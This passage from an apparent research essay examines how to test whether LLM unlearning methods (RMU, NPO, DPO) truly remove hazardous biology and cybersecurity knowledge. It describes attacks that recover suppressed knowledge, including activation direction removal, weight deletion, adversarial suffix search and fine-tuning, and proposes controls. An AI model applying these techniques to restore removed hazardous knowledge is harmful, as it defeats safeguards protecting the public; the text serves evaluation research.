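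Early decoding can find only what the model computes on that run, so its failure to find an answer would be weak evidence that RMU had removed the knowledge from the weights. RMU retrains layers 5 to 7, and the later layers then receive mostly noise on a forbidden topic. They may never compute the answer, even if their weights would produce it from normal input. The same RMU model scored 64.7% when Łucki and colleagues removed certain directions from its activations.

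Other probes have been more successful. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch and colleagues probed the activations of original and unlearned models and extracted knowledge from both at similar rates, according to Łucki and colleagues. This is evidence that unlearning left information behind, but the model may not be able to use the information a probe can decode.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $h_2$ is 1 when the correct answer is A and −1 when it is B. A classifier that reads $h_2$ is always right. But if the next layer multiplies $h_1$ by 1 and $h_2$ by 0, the information never affects the reply. A suffix could change that only by making the model pass the information to later layers in some other way.

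A trained classifier can also learn the task itself, as Shin and colleagues objected. Training the same classifier on a control model's activations would show how well it could perform by doing so.

A researcher can test whether the model uses the decoded information by changing it and checking whether the reply changes. In the two-number example, reversing the sign of $h_2$ would have no effect. If reversing such a direction in a real model made it switch from one answer to another, that would be evidence that the model uses the direction, though a large change could also disrupt the reply in other ways.

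### Removing directions and deleting weights

Łucki and colleagues looked for directions that unlearning had introduced into a model's activations. At each layer, they took the difference between the original and unlearned models' average activations on questions about the forgotten subject. They then removed the direction of that difference while the unlearned model answered questions.

In a separate test, they deleted between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights. They scored how important each weight was for text on the forgotten subject and for general questions, then deleted weights that mattered only for the former. In an unlearned model, these can be the weights that suppress the answers. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, with the MMLU score after the comma:

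| Model | No intervention | Directions removed | Weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9%, 57.1% | 64.7%, 57.3% | 54.0%, 56.5% |
| NPO | 29.5%, 52.1% | 45.1%, 45.6% | 40.4%, 50.0% |
| DPO | 27.9%, 49.7% | 50.7%, 46.7% | 50.4%, 50.4% |

The RMU result is perhaps the strongest evidence of suppressed knowledge in this group of tests. The intervention only subtracted directions from the activations, yet it restored accuracy to the original level without lowering the MMLU score. Łucki and colleagues used the original model to find these directions, but they applied the same ones to every question, so the directions could hardly have carried hundreds of separate answers.

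*Beyond forgetting* helps to explain why this works so well on RMU. Dang and colleagues prove that a random unit vector $u$ is nearly at right angles to any given concept direction $\lambda$ in a space with many dimensions $d$. For a small $\epsilon$ above a minimum that depends on $d$,

$$P\left(|\langle u, \lambda \rangle| \le \epsilon\right) \ge 1 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

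RMU pushes activations towards a random vector. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that such a vector has a cosine similarity of at most 0.05 with a given direction is at least 98.8%, so removing the vector's direction should leave almost everything the model needs in place. NPO has no such vector, and its effects may be spread over many directions.

Removing directions from a model can fail to reveal suppressed knowledge because it damages the model generally. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions at every layer of the NPO model for cybersecurity, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 32.7% to 23.4%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, to 25.6%, which is about chance. When they removed directions only at layer 15, the model scored 35.0% on cybersecurity and 55.4% on MMLU. An evaluator who tried only the broader intervention and didn't check MMLU might have mistaken the general damage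 for absent knowledge.

A narrow intervention can also recover too little knowledge. Removing a single direction across all layers of the RMU model brought accuracy to only 54.2%, about ten points lower than when a separate direction was removed at each layer.

The choice of which weights to delete can convey information to a model, even though deletion can't add new values. Łucki and colleagues chose the weights partly by using forget-set text. A stricter test would use text about some of the forgotten facts to choose the weights, then measure recovery on others.

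### Measuring how activations scatter

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for signs of knowledge without trying to extract an answer. They took questions with their answers and replaced the names with made-up ones, such as "Alex Ryden" for Harry Potter and "Crystal Academy" for Hogwarts. They then subtracted the activations for the altered text $a_i$ from those for the real text $q_i$:

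$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

The grammar and other features that the two texts share should largely cancel. If the model knows the subject, Peleg and colleagues expect the differences for many questions to point the same way. If it doesn't, they expect the differences to scatter, which they call fragmentation. After scaling all the differences to length 1, the average squared distance between pairs is

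$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is their average cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if all the differences point the same way and 2 if they are all at right angles.

In ten chat models, all nine of Peleg and colleagues' measures separated 96 questions about Harry Potter from 100 about TOFU's invented authors. Their main comparison used the layer that separated the two sets best, which exaggerates the gap, but a fixed layer 80% of the way through the model also separated them.

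Knowledge may not explain the whole contrast. The Harry Potter questions share a small cast, so the same replacement names recur. The TOFU questions are a random sample from a set about 200 authors, so most concern different people and use different replacement names. Repeatedly replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" could produce similar differences even in a model that knew nothing about the books. Questions about an invented series with its own recurring cast would be a fairer comparison.

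Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects: Harry Potter, *Star Wars* and Shakespeare. One of their criteria for successful unlearning was a score below 0.10 for overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers. Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B already scored 0.062 on Harry Potter, and all three models scored below 0.10 on Shakespeare. A score below 0.10 therefore doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything.

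They then compared fragmentation with the success of several attacks, including GCG. The suffix test was very small, with only the five shortest-answer questions for each combination of model, method and subject. The search also used the first eight tokens of the correct answer as its target, so the target could have supplied the answer, contrary to premise 4.

Another reason to doubt the suffix scores is that the original models scored zero for all three subjects, while many of the unlearned models scored between 60% and 100%. A suffix that produces the correct answer should, if anything, be easier to find on a model that hasn't been trained to avoid that answer. A figure caption also gives GCG's score on Llama-3 as zero under every method, but the full results list 100% for nine of the 15 combinations of unlearning method and subject.

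At layer 29, one measure of fragmentation had a correlation of −0.85 with suffix success, but across only 11 runs. Peleg and colleagues tested 4,224 combinations of measure, layer and attack. The correlation was barely significant after they corrected for all of these, and was not significant when they corrected within the suffix tests alone.

More scatter was associated with less recovery from examples in the prompt, but greater spread, a related measure, was associated with more recovery from suffixes. Fragmentation might help researchers decide which models to examine further, but it isn't yet a reliable test of whether the knowledge is gone.

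### Comparing prompt attacks with changes to the model

Che and colleagues compared many of these approaches in *Model Tampering Attacks*. Łucki and colleagues say that an earlier version of the paper covered eight methods of removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all of them vulnerable to existing attacks to varying degrees. According to Feng and colleagues, one result was that fine-tuning tends to set an upper bound on the success of adversarial prompts and of detection methods such as probing.

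Fine-tuning has an important advantage over a suffix search. If thorough fine-tuning on uninformative data recovers nothing, a suffix probably won't recover anything either, but a failed suffix search is not good evidence that fine-tuning would also fail.

The bound depends on how thorough the fine-tuning is. Łucki and colleagues recovered slightly more knowledge from the RMU model by removing directions than by training on ten examples. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new knowledge, which raises the score above what retained knowledge alone would produce. The test is therefore most informative when the score stays low, and a high score needs a control for new learning.

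### Models that never had the knowledge

The ideal control would be a model trained from scratch on text that excludes the subject, but Peleg and colleagues consider this too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the pretraining data in their 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*.

Models trained on filtered data could provide the control that suffix studies lack. The best design would use two models with the same architecture and training procedure, one trained on all the data and the other on the data with the hazardous subject filtered out. The experimenter would train the first model to unlearn that subject, then run the same suffix search on both.

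Unlearning also causes damage, which complicates the comparison. The noise from RMU makes a model perform badly on biology, while the filtered model would still answer ordinary biology questions well. The experimenter should therefore also apply RMU to a copy of the filtered model. A suffix that restores ordinary biology and test-taking skill would raise the scores of both RMU models, but only the one trained on all the data could have hazardous facts to recover.

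The same pair could also be a control for the other tests. After training on ten retain-set examples, the filtered model's score would measure how much benchmark patterns and ordinary biology contribute. A probe trained on the filtered model's activations would measure how many answers a classifier can infer from the questions. If removing directions raised both RMU models to the same score, the intervention would have undone the noise without revealing any hazardous facts.

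If the filter misses some documents on the subject, the control may have knowledge it is supposed to lack, and the test will understate what the unlearned model retained. A filter that removes too much could also take out ordinary biology, which would weaken the control and make the test overstate what the unlearned model retained. The experimenter can check for this with questions on neighbouring topics.

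### Distillation after unlearning

Lee and colleagues studied the distillation of unlearned models in 2025. In distillation, a developer trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a first, the teacher. A common objective is to minimise the average difference between their predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

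A student that starts from random weights can learn facts only from the training text or the teacher's outputs. It should therefore lack any fact that the teacher's weights retain but its outputs never contain.

This makes the student a useful comparison, provided that the training text is free of the forgotten subject. If a short period of fine-tuning brings back the godfather's name in the teacher but not in a student of similar ability, the name was probably suppressed in the teacher. The same comparison works for suffixes if researchers run a separate search on each model, since a suffix found only on the teacher might fail on the student because it doesn't transfer.

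Even if the teacher never writes the godfather's name, it may give that name a slightly higher probability than other names, and a student trained on the full probabilities could learn that difference. The opposite error is also possible, because a student might fail to give the name because it learned too little in general rather than because of unlearning.

The following table sets the tests against the errors that each helps to rule out:

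| Test | What it changes | Error it helps to rule out | Error that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated data | Weights | A weak suffix search taken for absent knowledge | Learned question patterns taken for retained facts |
| Relearning some facts and testing others | Weights | Suppression that unrelated training doesn't undo | Links between the training and test facts |
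| Decoding activations | Nothing in the model | An answer supplied by the prompt or by further training of the model | Information the model can't use, or noise that hides an answer |
| Removing directions | Activations | New facts taught by further training | General damage taken for absent knowledge |
| Deleting weights | Weights, by deletion only | New values learned from further training | Information conveyed by the choice of weights |
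| Measuring fragmentation | Nothing in the model | A refusal taken for absent knowledge | Repeated names taken for knowledge |
| Comparing with a filtered model | The pretraining data of the control | Guesses and ordinary biology taken for hazardous knowledge | A filter that removes too little or too much |
| Comparing with a distilled student | All the weights of the student | Information added by the test taken for retained facts | Traces in the teacher's outputs, or a weak student |
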